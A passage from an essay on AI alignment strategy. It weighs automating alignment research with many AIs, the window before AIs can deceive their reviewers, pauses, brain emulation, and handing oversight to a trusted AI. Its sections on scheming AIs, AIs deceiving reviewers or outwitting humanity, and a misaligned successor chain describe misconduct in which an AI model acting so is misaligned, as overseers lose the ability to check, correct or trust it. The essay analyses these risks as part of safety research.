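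This is an economic model, not a finding about alignment research, where the number of people is still rising. But managers already have an incentive to assign routine experiments to agents, which cost far less per hour than human researchers did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The newcomers who would have run those experiments then don't learn how they go wrong. A developer that wanted reviewers in ten years could pay newcomers to repeat some of the agents' experiments purely for practice. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in better ways to observe AI systems and in reliable data to check them against, while people set the aims and check the results.

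### Many AIs instead of many years

If people can't learn fast enough, they might use AI to make up for the missing time. Karnofsky wrote in the comments on Wentworth's post that if today's alignment researchers could succeed with a lot more time, they are also reasonably likely to succeed with many AIs of roughly human ability.

Carlsmith makes a related argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. If people could work out how to align superintelligence by themselves, they should also be able to build a safe AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, and have it help with the rest. Building that AI should be no harder than aligning superintelligence, and he thinks it would probably be much easier. On this argument, anyone who is hopeful about human researchers alone should be at least as hopeful about human researchers with AI, provided people have the time to take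 either route.

Karnofsky named two ways his conditional could fail. One is that future alignment research might need skills so different that today's best researchers couldn't assess it. The AIs would then advance the research without improving people's ability to check it, and more time would have helped only because people would have learned the new skills along the way.

The other problem is that a thousand AIs working for a year may not achieve what one person could in a thousand years, because some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a share s of the research has to proceed at human speed, because people must read the results and think about them, and n AIs divide up the rest. The research then goes faster by a factor of:

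1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If s is 20%, a thousand AIs make the research about five times as fast, and a million AIs do hardly any better. Karnofsky noted that AIs can get through a sequence of steps faster than people, which would shrink the part that has to go at human speed. But they can't do people's understanding for them. A developer could reduce s further by asking people to understand less of the research, but then those people would catch fewer of its mistakes.

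Companies would also have to use their AIs for this purpose. Critics point out that AI companies put most of their human researchers on making AI more capable, and will probably do the same with AIs that do research. One supporter of automation replied that spending a fixed 5% of effort on alignment might be enough, because the AIs doing alignment research would improve along with the systems they had to align. It might also be enough if a shortage of computing power slowed capabilities research more than alignment research. Another critic answered that if alignment is at least as hard as making AI capable, a company that spends 95% of its effort on capability will get a capable AI that isn't aligned. Nobody knows how the two compare in difficulty.

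Keeping AI out of alignment research also has a drawback. In Carlsmith's worst case, AI greatly speeds up the development of more capable AI, while making it safe still depends on a small number of slow humans. In the example, the understanding required would grow much faster, while human understanding would still grow by 20% a year.

### Useful before it can deceive

aysja doubted that AI can be useful for alignment before it can deceive people. Even if it can, that period may be short. Suppose deceiving reviewers takes 1.5 times as much capability as being useful. If capability grows by 50% a year, people have one year of help before the AI can deceive them. If people also learn enough to raise the capability needed for deception by 20% a year, they have about 22 months.

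One reply is that an AI's abilities don't have to improve at the same rate. A model could be excellent at proving theorems but poor at guessing what a reviewer will overlook. This reply is more convincing for mathematics than for alignment, because a good alignment researcher has to think about how AI systems might deceive people.

Carlsmith replies that AIs capable of taking control from people would probably also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts, since they would eventually have to solve the problem for themselves. He therefore expects that, for at least some period before any loss of control, somebody will have AIs that could do the research. People would still have to get the AIs to do it. This could work if the AIs turn out not to be scheming, or if people detect and prevent scheming. Developers might even get good research out of scheming AIs, but he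 finds this option frightening, and it would probably need strong checks on the research itself.

Good evidence that an AI isn't trying to deceive people would ease aysja's worry, but some critics think that evidence will come too late. One of them thinks there is about a 70% chance that any amount of AI thinking large enough to solve alignment would also be enough to outwit humanity, whether it came from a few brilliant systems or many ordinary ones.

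### Slowing AI development

Slowing AI development gives people more time whether or not AI can safely help them. But Carlsmith worries that a lot of restraint, such as a sustained global pause, would be hard to achieve. He thinks that if there is only a little restraint, people's prospects depend heavily on automating alignment research safely.

A short pause may also help less than it seems to. Suppose people start at 0.8 and developers hold the requirement at 1.0 for two years. People reach about 1.15, so they can check the next system. If the requirement then grows by 50% a year again, they fall behind in less than eight months. They would gain more if they used the pause to speed up their own learning, or to build something that stayed useful afterwards, such as a reliable test for scheming.

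The timing of a pause matters too. If developers paused today, researchers would have years to work on theory and study current models, but they might learn little about failures that only appear in more capable systems. A later pause would give them better systems to study and more help from AI, at greater risk. One participant in the debate over automated alignment thought that pausing for even a few years at roughly human-level AI would massively improve the situation, but seemed unlikely to happen. A company that pauses alone can't keep the amount of understanding needed from growing if a competitor builds the next system.

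### Making people more capable

Human understanding might also grow faster if people raised human intelligence. Carlsmith discusses doing this through whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a person's brain as software. An emulated researcher could work faster than the original, and there could be many copies of her. She might also have human values from the start, so people wouldn't have to work out how to give them to her. Carlsmith thinks that if neither human researchers nor AIs of similar ability could solve alignment, enhanced people might be the main alternative to never building superintelligence.

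Nobody can emulate a human brain today, and Carlsmith worries that these methods would take too long unless developers showed great restraint. Biological methods would probably be slower, since a child born with unusual gifts would need twenty years or more to become a researcher. AI might speed up the work on emulation, but then people would have to check that the AI had copied a brain correctly, including the parts that make someone honest.

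Enhanced researchers would still have to convince ordinary executives and officials, who might not be able to follow their solution. But those people would have more experience judging whether to trust a person than whether to trust an AI.

### Trusting an AI established earlier

People might only need to check one AI system, rather than every new one as the example has assumed so far. If they could establish during the first year, while they are still ahead, that a particular AI was trustworthy and good at alignment research, they could rely on its judgement of later systems that they couldn't check themselves.

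Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in making sure the AIs' alignment research is safe and good. He stresses that using AIs as good as the best human researchers doesn't require a hand-off. The AIs could continue their research while people evaluated it and stepped in only when they found a problem. People would then slow the research down less, but by the time they found a mistake, other work might already depend on it.

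After a full hand-off, each trusted AI has to help produce a trustworthy successor. If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that the first ten all succeed is about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. Supporters of a hand-off could fairly object that the steps needn't be equally risky, because trustworthy AIs would get better at alignment and could correct earlier mistakes. But a misaligned AI might not try to correct them.

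A trustworthy AI can also be wrong. An honest physicist in 1880 would have said that the aether existed. Likewise, an AI that people had good reason to trust might approve its successor because of a mistake it shared with the people who trained it.

The trusted AI would need time too. One supporter of deferring to AI made a deliberately crude guess that things would go well if the AIs could do the equivalent of twenty consecutive years of research, with more than 100,000 working in parallel, before systems became much more capable. The AIs might do this in far less than twenty years, but they could still have too little time if a company used most of its AIs to build the next system.

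If people defer to AI, they need to keep up for less time, but their last check matters more. They would have to use what they understood about alignment at that point to decide whether to trust the first AI, and its behaviour with little power might be poor evidence of how it would behave with much more. If they wrongly trusted it, they might never find out, because they would be relying on it to tell them.
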